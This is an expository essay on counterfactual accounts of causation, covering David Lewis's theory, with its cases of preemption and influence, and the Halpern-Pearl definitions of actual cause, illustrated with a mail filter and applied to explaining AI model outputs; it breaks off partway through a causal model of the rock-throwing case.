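# Counterfactual accounts of causation, from Lewis to Halpern and Pearl, and their use in explaining what AI models do

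## What it means to say that an output happened because of something

Counterfactual accounts of causation explain how one event causes another in terms of what would have happened without the first. The philosopher David Lewis published the best-known theory of this kind in 1973. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl restated the idea using systems of equations. Researchers now apply their definitions to AI models to explain what caused an output. For example, an applicant turned down by a credit model may want to know which facts led to the refusal.

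A mail filter, a far simpler system, can show what such a question involves. Suppose the filter flags every email that contains a link and comes from an unknown sender, and no others. An email with a link arrives from an unknown sender, the filter flags it, and the owner of the mailbox says it was flagged because of the link.

### Particular events and general tendencies

The owner's statement is about one email, while the statement that links raise the chance of a flag is about emails in general. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, makes the same distinction between the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer and the claim that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for thirty years. Halpern says scientists are probably most concerned with general claims. A particular event that caused another particular event is called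 an *actual cause* of it.

The filter shows how the general claim can be true while the particular one is false. Suppose that one email in five comes from an unknown sender, whatever it contains. If someone put a link into each of 1,000 emails, the filter would flag 200 of them, and if someone removed every link, it would flag none. Links therefore raise the chance of a flag from 0 to 20 per cent across all the emails, but a link changes the result only for the 200 from unknown senders, not for the other 800.

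A causal claim can be true of a particular event but false in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a golfer whose ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, even though nobody has ever drunk one. This is a difficulty for philosophers, Lewis among them, who read general causal claims as generalisations about particular ones, because there is no particular death to generalise from. Some philosophers still defend that reading.

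The same confusion turns up in work on language models. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that also apply to the filter. Do flagged emails contain links more often than other emails? If someone adds links to a batch of emails, does the share that is flagged change? Would this email still have been flagged without its link? Only the last question concerns a particular event, and an average over many emails does not answer it. Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers on how models work internally, and concluded that a reader could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. A language model did the initial coding and judged the strength of each claim largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false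 findings.

Lewis's theory and Halpern and Pearl's definitions are about particular events, and so is everything that follows.

### The but-for test

Lewis wrote that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) places this remark at the root of the counterfactual approach. The difference is from what would have happened without the cause, and we express it with a counterfactual conditional, such as "if the email had contained no link, the filter would not have flagged it". This describes a situation that never occurred, so we need a rule for working out what would have happened. Lewis's rule was to compare possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one, while Halpern and Pearl work out the answer by solving equations.

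Lawyers have long used the conditional "but for A, B would not have occurred" as a test of causation. When it is true, B *counterfactually depends* on A, and A is a *but-for cause* of B. The link in the stranger's email passes this test, and so does the unknown sender, because the filter would have let the same message through from a friend. The owner was right to say that the filter flagged the email because of the link, but would be wrong to call the link the only cause, and the test does not rank either cause above the other.

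Lewis restricted which counterfactual conditionals establish causation. The two events must be distinct, so that neither includes or implies the other. Writing "Larry" requires writing "rr", but writing "rr" does not cause the writing of "Larry". Similarly, an email that contains a link to a shop would not contain one if it had no links, but that dependence is logical rather than causal. Lewis also excluded reasoning backwards from effects to causes. Someone might argue that if the filter had not flagged the message, the sender would have to have been a friend. If that conditional counted, the flag would be a cause of the sender being a stranger.

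### Causal models

Halpern and Pearl get the direction of dependence from the way they write down a system. In Halpern's presentation, a causal model *M* has four ingredients:

- a set 𝒰 of outside (or *exogenous*) variables, whose values depend on factors that the model leaves out;
- a set 𝒱 of inside (or *endogenous*) variables, whose values the model itself determines;
- for every variable *X*, a set ℛ(*X*) of possible values;
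- for every inside variable *X*, an equation that gives the value of *X* once the values of the other variables are known.

The filter needs two outside variables, *U*₁ for whatever led the writer to include a link or not, and *U*₂ for whatever put the sender in the address book or kept them out of it. It has three inside variables, *Link*, *Unknown* and *Flag*. Every variable takes the value 1 for yes or 0 for no. The equations are

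*Link* = *U*₁
*Unknown* = *U*₂
*Flag* = *Link* × *Unknown*

Each equation runs in one direction and can't be rearranged. In the third, the link and the sender determine the flag, but it does not follow that the flag and the sender determine the link. Halpern also assumes that the model contains no feedback, meaning the inside variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one.

A *context*, which Halpern writes as *u*, is a set of values for the outside variables. In a model without feedback, each context has exactly one solution, which can be found by working through the variables in order. For the stranger's email, the context is (1, 1), so *Link* = 1, *Unknown* = 1 and *Flag* = 1 × 1 = 1. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes this solution as the actual world, in which causal relationships are evaluated.

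An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. It replaces that variable's equation and leaves every other equation alone. The expression [*Y* ← *y*]φ means that the outcome φ would hold if *Y* were set to *y*, and

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*Y* ← *y*]φ

means that this is true in model *M* and context *u*. To check it, one swaps the equation for *Y* and solves again in the same context. Here is the calculation for the claim that the filter would not have flagged the stranger's email without its link:

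| | Equations as they stand | After setting *Link* to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *Link* | *U*₁ = 1 | **0** |
| *Unknown* | *U*₂ = 1 | *U*₂ = 1 |
| *Flag* | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

So (*M*, (1, 1)) ⊨ [*Link* ← 0](*Flag* = 0), and the conditional is true. Setting *Flag* to 0 instead would replace only the last equation and leave *Unknown* at 1, so the backwards argument about the friend fails in a causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that the equations and the intervention determine whether such a conditional is true, without any further judgement about which possible worlds are most similar to ours.

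The but-for test can now be stated exactly. *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of φ in (*M*, *u*) if *X* = *x* and φ both hold there, and there is at least one other value *x*′ for which (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′]¬φ, where ¬ means "not". A yes-or-no variable has only one alternative value, but a variable with the values friend, colleague and stranger has two, so anyone reporting the result should say which one they used.

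Running the test in every context of the filter gives the following:

| *Link* | *Unknown* | *Flag* | But-for causes of the flag, or of its absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the link; the unknown sender |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | the known sender |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | the missing link |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The causes differ across the four rows even though the equations are the same, so a claim about an actual cause is incomplete without a context. The last row is also rather strange, because there were good reasons why the filter did not flag the email, yet the test identifies none of them.

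### A trained model as a causal model

In most sciences, the equations are hard to get right, and an economist's equation for how wages depend on prices may be wrong. A neural network is a long calculation in which each unit computes a number, its *activation*, from numbers computed earlier. Training adjusts the weights in those calculations, and once it stops, anyone who has the file of weights has every equation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that in one obvious sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about such a system. They contrast it with weather, brains and economies, because a researcher can measure and change each number in a network with perfect precision. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls neural networks complete causal graphs, which fully account for how any valid input becomes an output.

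The email filter could itself be a very small network. Let a single unit compute

*H* = max(0, *Link* + *Unknown* − 1)

and let *Flag* = *H*. With a link and an unknown sender, *H* = 1; in the other three cases it is 0. The rule and the network are both causal models, in line with the observation in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) that one formalism covers symbolic computations and neural networks alike. In the network, though, there is a new place to intervene. Setting *H* to 0, a simple case of what researchers call ablation, removes the flag from the stranger's email, so the activity of the unit is a but-for cause too.

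Joshi and colleagues doubt that rerunning a model with one number changed usually gives a counterfactual about the original run. On their account, one must first infer the unobserved factors behind the run, then make the change, then carry those factors forward, and standard experiments that overwrite activations perform only the second step. Mueller considers counterfactuals in networks easy to obtain. Much of the disagreement goes away once the variables are specified. If they are the network's own numbers, the input is recorded, and the calculation involves no chance, then the input is the whole context and nothing remains to infer. The doubt is reasonable when the variables are concepts, such as "location" or "honesty", that a researcher has read into the activations, because those concepts don't appear in the network's equations. It is also reasonable when the model draws its answer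 at random, because the draw is then part of the context.

Someone who can't inspect a network's internals can still use a cruder model. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) treats a network as a causal model with only two layers, the input features and the output, joined by an unknown function. An outsider can run the but-for test on such a model by changing a feature and querying the network again, but can't tell what happened between the input and the output.

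Someone who knows all the equations must therefore still choose which variables to put in the model. These can be input features, as in the two-layer model, or internal components. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses whole layers, single neurons, attention heads (parts that move information between positions in a text) and directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Including all of a network's numbers would leave nothing out, but there are too many for anyone to understand. A poor choice of variables can also hide structure in the network. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), studying individual neurons will not be illuminating if the network stores its information in combinations that do not line up with them.

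For a model that reads language, the variables may also be pieces of text, and the choice of variables can change whether something counts as a cause. Suppose the stranger's email contained two links. If a single variable, *Link*, is 1 when there is any link at all, the presence of a link is a but-for cause of the flag. If each link has its own variable, neither link is a but-for cause, because the filter would still have flagged the email for the other one. So "because of the link", which was clear enough for the original message, is ambiguous for this one and fails the but-for test on one reading.

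The but-for test can miss causes, but any cause it finds is also a cause under all three versions of the definition that Halpern and Pearl developed, as Halpern proves. It misses causes in two situations. In *preemption*, one cause brings about the effect, and a backup that would otherwise have done so is cut off, as when one filter flags a message that a second filter would have flagged if the first had let it through. In *overdetermination*, two or more causes operate together and each is enough for the effect by itself, as with the email that contains two links. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) sums up the remedy as a but-for test conditional on something else, which Halpern and Pearl call a contingency.

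## Two assassins and two rock throwers: Lewis's counterfactual theory

Redundant causes troubled Lewis's theory from its earliest form. In 1958, at about seventeen, Lewis wrote a term paper for his first philosophy class. It defined "C causes E" as "Without C, no E, and with C, E". His teacher, Jerome Shaffer, responded with a counterexample. A book rests on a table and is also tied by a rope to the ceiling, so if either support were removed, the other would hold the book up. On Lewis's definition, neither support is a cause of the book's staying where it is, but Shaffer wrote that surely either one is. *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation* (Beebee, 2022) tells this story and explains why the proposal was still bold. Most philosophers of the time either ignored causation or took it to be a kind of regularity, in which events of one sort always follow events of another.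 Lewis's definition required no regularity, so the Treaty of Versailles could be a cause of the Second World War even if no law connects treaties with wars.

Lewis later set cases like the book aside. He thought they couldn't decide between theories, because when two causes have an equal claim, it is unclear whether we want to call each of them a cause or only the pair. He regarded preemption as the severe test, because in those cases everyone agrees which candidate was the cause.

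### Closest worlds

To define causation by counterfactual conditionals, Lewis first had to say when such a conditional is true. Suppose a dry match would have lit if someone had struck it. It doesn't follow that the match would have lit if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. Whether the conditional is true depends on which actual facts we hold fixed, and those vary with what we suppose. Defining them as the facts that would still have been true is circular, because that definition relies on a counterfactual.

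Lewis and Robert Stalnaker avoided the circle by using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might have been. The more a world resembles the actual one, the *closer* it is. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if at least one world with both A and C is closer to ours than every world with A but without C. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. The closest worlds in which someone strikes the match contain ordinary air, so the match lights. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as this one, but most philosophers who use his truth condition do not.

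Critics soon objected that closeness gives the wrong answer about President Nixon and the nuclear button. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world in which he presses it and a wire fails is surely more like ours than a world in ruins is. *Counterfactuals and Causation*, by Collins, Hall and Paul, reports Lewis's answer that we should look for a standard of similarity that makes the right conditionals true, rather than start from our first impressions of similarity. His standard has two main rules. The more important is to avoid large and widespread violations of the actual laws of nature. The second is to maximize the region in which the facts match actual history perfectly. The failed wire prevents the war, but it does not restore a perfect match, since Nixon would still remember pressing the button. Lewis fitted this standard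 to conditionals that people already accept, so it is not independent evidence for them.

The same standard supports Lewis's ban on reasoning backwards from effects to causes. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a world that obeys all of them and differs from ours today must also differ from it throughout the past. Lewis therefore allows a small miracle, in which history matches ours until shortly before the event, a tiny violation of law prevents the event, and the laws then hold again. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, applies this to a barometer that falls before a storm. To check whether the fall caused the storm, we keep the low air pressure and imagine that the barometer failed to respond to it. The storm would still have come, so the falling barometer did not cause it. Lewis accepts that people may also reason backwards, saying that if the barometer hadn't fallen, the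 pressure would not have been low and there would have been no storm, but he rules this out when they are looking for causes.

### The two assassins

Lewis used the term *causal dependence* for counterfactual dependence between two distinct events that both occurred. In 1973 he took it to be sufficient but not necessary for causation. An example with two assassins shows why it is not necessary. A and B agree that one of them will shoot a dictator, and both take aim. A pulls her trigger and her shot kills him. B sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. A's taking aim was a cause of the death, but the death does not depend on it, because B would have fired if A had not taken aim.

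Lewis's solution is to look for a *causal chain*, a finite sequence of actual events in which each event after the first causally depends on the one before it. One event causes another if a causal chain leads from the first to the second. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, A's bullet in mid-flight supplies the middle link:

| Suppose this had not happened | What would have followed | Dependence? |
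|---|---|---|
| A takes aim | Her bullet would not have been in flight | Yes |
| A's bullet is in flight | The dictator would have lived, since B had already held his fire | Yes |
| A takes aim | The dictator would still have died, since B would have fired | No |

The second row relies on the ban on reasoning backwards. To work out what would have happened without the bullet in flight, Lewis keeps everything up to that moment as it was. A has fired, B has stood down, and a small miracle removes the bullet. The dictator survives, so his death depends on the bullet, and the chain from A's taking aim to his death is complete. Without the ban, one could argue that if the bullet had not been in flight, A would never have taken aim, and B would then have fired. No such chain starts from B's taking aim, because B never fired.

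Lewis's theory departs from the lawyers' but-for test in one respect. Each event in a causal chain must depend counterfactually on the one before it, but the last event need not depend on the first. Andreas and Günther point out in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that accounts of this kind abandon the idea that causation is nothing but counterfactual dependence between actual events.

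### What the chain costs

If causation consists of chains, it must be *transitive*, meaning that whenever c causes d and d causes e, c causes e. Many philosophers doubt that causation is transitive because of cases like one that Ned Hall devised. A boulder comes loose above a mountain path and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to keep walking, since the boulder would otherwise have hit the hiker. By transitivity, the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking, which sounds wrong because the boulder was a threat to the hiker.

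In Douglas Ehring's example, which involves no threat, Jones puts potassium salts into a hot fire, and the flame turns purple but is otherwise unchanged. The purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, but it is hard to believe that the salts caused the ignition.

Lewis collected many examples like the boulder, all with the same form. One side makes a move that would have brought it victory if left uncountered, but its opponent counters the move and wins. In one example, a dog bites off a bomber's right forefinger, so he sets off his bomb with his left hand. Lewis concludes that the dog bite caused the explosion. He admits to some ambivalence, but traces the contrary intuition to mistakes. We may think that an event which prevented one version of the outcome can't also have caused another. We may confuse what generally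 leads to an outcome with what led to it this time, since dog bites do not usually lead to explosions. Or we may be noticing that the outcome would have happened anyway, which is equally true of the dictator's death. He adds that historians trace chains of causes over long periods and conclude that the first event caused the last.

The comparison with the dictator is a good reply to anyone who rejects the boulder as a cause only because the hiker would have walked on without it. But the cases still differ, because the assassin's action led to the bullet that killed the dictator, while the boulder only created a danger and prompted the response that removed it. That difference may be why people count the assassin as a cause and not the boulder.

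L. A. Paul and Cei Maslen defend transitivity against the purple flame differently, by denying that the two steps share a middle event. For Paul, causes and effects are *aspects* of events. The salts caused the flame's being purple, but the flame's touching the nearby material caused it to ignite. Maslen instead specifies an alternative to each cause and effect. Adding the salts rather than leaving them out caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow. The presence of a purple fire rather than no fire caused the material to ignite rather than not. "Purple rather than yellow" and "a fire rather than no fire" are different, so the steps don't form a chain. Lewis thought the two proposals were much the same. Neither helps with the boulder, because the boulder caused the hiker to duck rather than not duck, and ducking rather than not ducking saved the hiker. Maslen also accepts that whether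 one event caused another depends on which alternatives the speaker has in mind.

Lewis had a strong reason to defend transitivity, since the chain was his only way to handle the assassin case. A theory that handled preemption differently could deny that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking.

### Suzy and Billy

Hall also supplied the case that the chain doesn't solve. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and a moment later Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering. But if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the shattering does not depend on her throw.

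Suzy's rock in mid-flight seems to play the same role as the assassin's bullet, and it does depend on her throw. But if a small miracle removed her rock and left everything earlier unchanged, Billy's rock would still shatter the bottle. Choosing a later moment doesn't help, because Billy's rock is close behind even when Suzy's is a centimetre from the glass. Assassin B gave up while A's bullet was still in flight, and from then on the death depended on the bullet. Billy's rock, however, could still break the bottle right up until Suzy's shattered it. Lewis called the assassins a case of *early preemption* and the rock throwers a case of *late preemption*, and he proposed new solutions to the second in 1986 and again in 2000.

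An obvious reply is that without Suzy the bottle would have shattered a moment later, in a different shattering. This reply treats events as *fragile*, so that a small change in the time or manner of an event replaces it with another event. Lewis accepted the reply in some cases. If the authorities had not hanged the outlaw Ned Kelly, he would eventually have died a different death. But we don't usually think of events this way. Lewis once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. Fragility also produces far too many causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, then dinner becomes a cause of the victim's death, because without dinner the victim would have died at a different time. Even a distant planet would count as a cause of the shattering, because it pulls slightly on Suzy's rock and so slightly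 changes how the bottle shatters.

In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed *quasi-dependence*. If Suzy threw in exactly the same way with Billy absent, the shattering would depend on her throw. What happens between her hand and the bottle is practically the same in both cases, and whether a process is causal should be determined by the process itself and the laws of nature, not by who else is nearby. So if the process is causal when Billy is absent, it is also causal when he is present.

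Lewis came to think that this was "a bad idea". One of his objections concerns a world in which flying objects sometimes make small random jumps, and in which the two rocks are exactly alike. Billy's throw, the flight of his rock until just before it reaches the bottle's place, and then the impact of Suzy's rock match the events of another case, in which Billy throws alone and his rock makes a small jump before striking the bottle. Since the shattering depends on Billy's throw in that case, it quasi-depends on his throw in the original one, and Billy counts as a cause even though Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

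He raised a more ordinary problem with *double prevention*, in which a cause prevents something that would have prevented the effect. An escort pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. The destruction depends on what the pilot did. If the interceptor had been about to receive an order to turn back, the destruction would not have depended on the pilot, even though the pilot would have done exactly the same things. Causation here depends on the surroundings as well as on the process. There may not even be a process to compare, because very little happens between the shooting and the bombing.

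### Causation as influence

Lewis presented his final theory in lectures at Harvard in 1999 and published it the following year. He started from Paul's proposal that an effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, the effect would not have occurred *or would have occurred later*. We can then say that Suzy hastened the shattering without deciding whether a later shattering would have been a different event. Lewis wanted to include every way in which whether, when and how one event happens depends on whether, when and how another does, because he saw no reason to give special treatment to lateness, or to time.

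For this, he defined an *alteration* of an event as either the event as it was or a slightly different happening in its place. He did not say whether the different happening would be the same event or a new one. The test pairs several alterations of the cause, c₁, c₂ and so on, none too far from what actually happened, with alterations of the effect, e₁, e₂ and so on. The cause *influences* the effect if each alteration of the effect would have occurred had its paired alteration of the cause occurred, and the alterations of the effect are not all the same. Lewis compared the test to finding out how a machine works by wiggling one part and seeing what else wiggles. He kept the chain, so one event causes another if a series of influences leads from the first to the second.

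If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference, so Suzy's throw was the cause. Billy's rock does exert a gravitational pull on hers, but Lewis answers that this influence is tiny compared with that of her throw, and that we may ignore it as we ignore the dust in a box we call empty.

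Influence also dealt with *trumping* preemption, discovered by Jonathan Schaffer, in which the backup process may run all the way to the end. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who hear both but always obey the higher rank, advance because of the major's order. Quasi-dependence wrongly counts the sergeant's order as a cause too, because the process it starts is just what it would have been had he shouted alone. Influence distinguishes the two orders because the soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", but would still have advanced if only the sergeant had.

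The theory relies heavily on the words "not too far". If Billy had thrown before Suzy, his rock would have broken the bottle earlier and differently, so his throw also counts as an influence unless we exclude that alteration. Similarly, the soldiers might have obeyed the sergeant if he had shouted earlier. Lewis ruled such changes too distant, and hoped that the vagueness of his definition would match the vagueness of our idea of a cause. One of his examples supports this, in which a fielder catches a ball heading towards a window, but a high, thick wall stands in between. People hesitate over whether the catch saved the window, and on Lewis's account this is because they are unsure whether to consider the remote possibility of the ball getting past the wall. But nobody hesitates to say that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle, and Lewis did not supply the measure of distance the theory needs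 there, one that excludes an earlier throw by Billy but admits a slightly earlier throw by Suzy.

Jonathan Bennett's forest fire example suggests that Lewis's influence theory also counts too many events as causes. Rain in December delays a fire that would have started in January, and the forest burns in February. The rain affected when and how the forest burned, so under the theory it was a cause of the fire. Bennett thought common sense would call it a cause of the delay and not of the fire. Lewis was willing to count delaying events as causes, but that also makes the poisoned man's dinner a cause of his death, a result that was one of Lewis's reasons for rejecting fragile events.

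*Influence* may exclude some real causes too. *Causation, influence, and effluence* gives the case of Pam, who presses a button and electrocutes Vic. A detective could explain Vic's death by what she did, and a judge would blame her for it. The paper concludes that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Buttons are a problem for Lewis because many of them deliver the same result however one presses them. If a backup would also have delivered that result, the effect may not vary with the press at all.

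Lewis needed the chain for cases of this sort. In one, taken from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and can read in his brain what he will do. She would take control of him if he were going to do anything else, but he isn't, so she does nothing. If Jones's earlier brain state had been different, her intervention would have produced the same behaviour, so that state does not influence what he does. Lewis inserts a middle step after she has decided not to intervene. Jones's earlier brain state influences this step, which in turn influences his behaviour because it is then too late for her to act. Critics still disagree about which cases this reply can handle. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that a scenario of Hall's is a better argument against Lewis than Schaffer's counterexample because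 it contains no such stepwise influence.

Lewis also said that one event can be more of a cause than another, because influence comes in degrees. Goh (2020), in *Degrees of Causation*, thinks the theory gets these comparisons wrong. Michael Strevens had offered a counterexample to Lewis in which two people, Sylvie and Bruno, fire balls at a jar, and Sungho Choi had disputed it. Goh argues that even if Choi is right, the theory doesn't match how much of a cause we take each shot to be.

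### Causes that only raise a chance

Everything so far assumes that the past and the laws of nature determine what happens. Lewis thought they probably don't, and that most causes only make their effects more probable. Suppose a bomb will explode if a Geiger counter near some radioactive material registers enough clicks within ten minutes, and a dial sets how many clicks are enough. The dial is at a setting that makes an explosion very unlikely. Someone turns it to a setting that makes an explosion more likely, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, but we can't say that the bomb would not have exploded otherwise, because there was a small chance of an explosion even at the old setting.

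In 1986 Lewis therefore widened his definition. One event now causally depends on another if its chance of occurring would have been much lower without the other. The original definition becomes the special case in which the chance falls from 1 to 0. As before, one event causes another if a chain of causal dependence links them.

Lewis later gave a counterexample to this himself. One terrorist puts an unreliable bomb on Flight 13, and another puts one on Flight 17. Only the bomb on Flight 13 explodes, and a newspaper prints the headline "Airline bomb disaster", which it would also have printed if the other bomb or both had exploded. Suppose each bomb had a one-in-ten chance of exploding, independently of the other. The chance of the headline was then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. With only one of the bombs, whichever it was, the chance would have been 10 per cent. The definition therefore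 implies that either both bombs caused the headline or neither did, when in fact only the one on Flight 13 did. Lewis wanted to count only increases in the chance of the chain of events that actually led to the effect. But a definition of causation would be circular if it mentioned what led to the effect, and he said he had no other way to put it.

### The direction of time

Lewis thought backward causation was conceivable, so he tried to derive the direction of causation from the fact that events leave many traces, rather than stipulate that causes come before effects. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, tests this with Gretta, who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. To find out what would have happened if she hadn't, Lewis keeps the past and inserts a small miracle just before 8:00. A rival world keeps everything after 8:05 and changes the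 past instead. Lewis believed that such a world would need an enormous miracle to produce Gretta's memories, the empty shell and the cooked egg without any cracking. Elga shows that a tiny one is enough. If we follow the actual events backwards from 8:05, the egg uncooks and leaps into its shell, which requires extraordinarily precise coordination among molecules in the pan and the air. If we move a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and run the laws backwards again, the coordination fails. The egg stays in the pan, and at no earlier time did Gretta crack it. Her memories and the shell still exist at 8:05, but they are misleading. This world has one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from then on, so by Lewis's standard it is at least as close to ours as the world with the miracle before 8:00.

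Jeffrey Dunn defends Lewis by arguing that similarity between worlds should also depend on the laws of the special sciences, in which he includes the second law of thermodynamics. Collins and colleagues call the problem serious but warn against overstating it, and they too suggest giving weight to how entropy behaves across a whole world. Either change might restore the direction, but thermodynamics would then explain it, where Lewis had relied on miracles. The objection doesn't apply to Halpern and Pearl's equations, because whoever writes them chooses the direction of each one, but for the same reason the equations don't explain why causes come before their effects.

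### A later defence

Most philosophers who work on particular causes now use causal models. Paul Noordhof is one of the few who have continued in Lewis's manner. In *A variety of causes* (2020), he proposes that a cause raises the chance of its effect above a background level through a complete causal chain. That seems to exclude the bomb on Flight 17 as a cause, since it never exploded. The book also has a chapter on the non-transitivity of causation, though Lewis maintained to the end that causation is transitive.

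The review of *A Variety of Causes* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a simplified version of the definition for cases without chance. We choose a set of possible events and suppose that none of them happens. A candidate cause passes the first part of the test if the effect would then occur with it and not without it. Assassin A passes if we suppose that B never took aim, but B also passes if we suppose that A never took aim, so Noordhof adds a second condition. When the chosen events are removed, the effect must not also depend on something that never actually happened, and this must still hold if we add more events to the set while the effect continues to depend on the candidate. When A is removed, the death depends on a shot from B, and B is ruled out because he never fired. Billy's case has a similar gap in the process, since his rock never struck the bottle.

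Noordhof's test resembles Halpern and Pearl's, except that he only supposes events away, while they may also hold fixed that something did happen. The review shows what follows from this with diagrams of neurons, one of which has the same structure as the boulder case. If we hold fixed that the boulder is about to reach the hiker's head, but suppose that it never came loose, the hiker would not have ducked and could not have walked on. Tests that allow this supposition, including the one Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, therefore make the boulder a cause of the hiker's walking on. Noordhof does not allow it, and so avoids the conclusion. But suppose someone wedges the boulder in place before it can fall, so the hiker never ducks. Noordhof lets us suppose the ducking away, and the hiker's walking on then depends on the wedge, because without it the boulder would have hit someone who did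 not duck. The wedge therefore counts as a cause, although it only stopped a boulder that, by the same theory, would have had no effect on the walk.

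## A broken bottle, a forest fire and a loaded gun: Halpern and Pearl's definitions

Halpern observes that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, we point out that her rock actually hit the bottle and his did not. We can use the same fact to repair the but-for test. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle would have stayed whole had Suzy not thrown, so her throw was a cause.

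A contingency is a setting of other variables under which we run the but-for test. Here, the contingency is that Billy misses. Contingencies need limits, because Billy's throw also passes the test if we are allowed to suppose that Suzy never threw. Halpern and Pearl proposed one set of limits in *Causes and Explanations* (2001). They tightened it in the 2005 journal version because of a counterexample, and Halpern replaced it with a simpler one in 2015. All three versions make Suzy's throw a cause and Billy's not, but they give different results in other cases.

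### Three conditions

In every version a cause has the form *X* = *x*, where *X* may be one variable or several. It is an actual cause of an outcome φ in model *M* and context *u* if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ, where ∧ means "and". The cause and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: The but-for test succeeds under a permitted contingency.
- AC3: No smaller set of the variables in *X* meets AC1 and AC2.

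AC3 requires that a cause have no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. The versions of the definition differ only in AC2.

The 2015 form of AC2 is the simplest. It requires a set *W* of other variables, with actual values *w*, and an alternative setting *x*′ of *X*, such that

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬φ

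In words, we change the candidate cause, hold a set *W* of other variables at their actual values, and let the rest follow their equations. The candidate passes if the outcome then fails to occur for at least one choice of *W*. If *W* is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. Halpern calls (*W*, *w*, *x*′) a *witness* to the claim that *X* = *x* is a cause. Anyone who gives the witness along with the claim tells us what they changed and what they held fixed.

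### The bottle

Halpern and Pearl describe the scene with five yes-or-no variables. *ST* and *BT* record whether Suzy and Billy throw, *SH* and *BH* whether their rocks hit the bottle, and *BS* whether the bottle shatters. The context makes both of them throw, and the other equations are

*SH* = *ST*
*BH* = *BT* × (1 − *SH*)
*BS* = max(*SH*, *BH*)

The equation for *BH* means that Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit already. The table shows what happens under four settings, with the values we impose in bold.

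| | As it happened | Suzy does not throw | Suzy does not throw, and Billy's miss stays fixed | Billy does not throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ST* | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 |
| *BT* | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| *SH* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *BH* | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| *BS* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because without it Billy's rock would have hit the bottle. It passes once we hold *BH* at its actual value of 0, so it is a cause under the 2015 definition. Billy's throw fails whichever variables we hold at their actual values, because removing it changes no other variable. Nor can it be part of a larger cause, because saving the bottle would require changing Suzy's throw or her hit, and each of those is a cause on its own.

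If the hits are left out, the model has only the two throws and the equation *BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*). Swapping Suzy's and Billy's throws doesn't change this equation, so no definition based only on the equations and the values could count one throw as a cause and not the other. The same model would describe two rocks that hit the bottle at the same instant. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model can show that one event and not another was the cause only if it has a variable whose value would have been different if the other event had been the cause. They compare this with evidence in court, where a lawyer may point out that the fatal bullet entered from the left, whereas a shot by the other suspect would have entered from the right. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, counts it as an advantage that two closely related models can give different causes, because people can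 then argue openly about which model better describes the world.

One might suspect that the variable *BH* smuggles in the answer. Halpern and Pearl raise this objection themselves, since what really makes Billy's rock miss is that the bottle is already in pieces. They respond with a model that mentions only times. Let *H*₁ and *H*₂ record whether something hits the bottle at the time of Suzy's throw and at the time of Billy's, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ record whether the bottle is in pieces at those times:

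*H*₁ = *ST*
*S*₁ = *H*₁
*H*₂ = *BT* × (1 − *S*₁)
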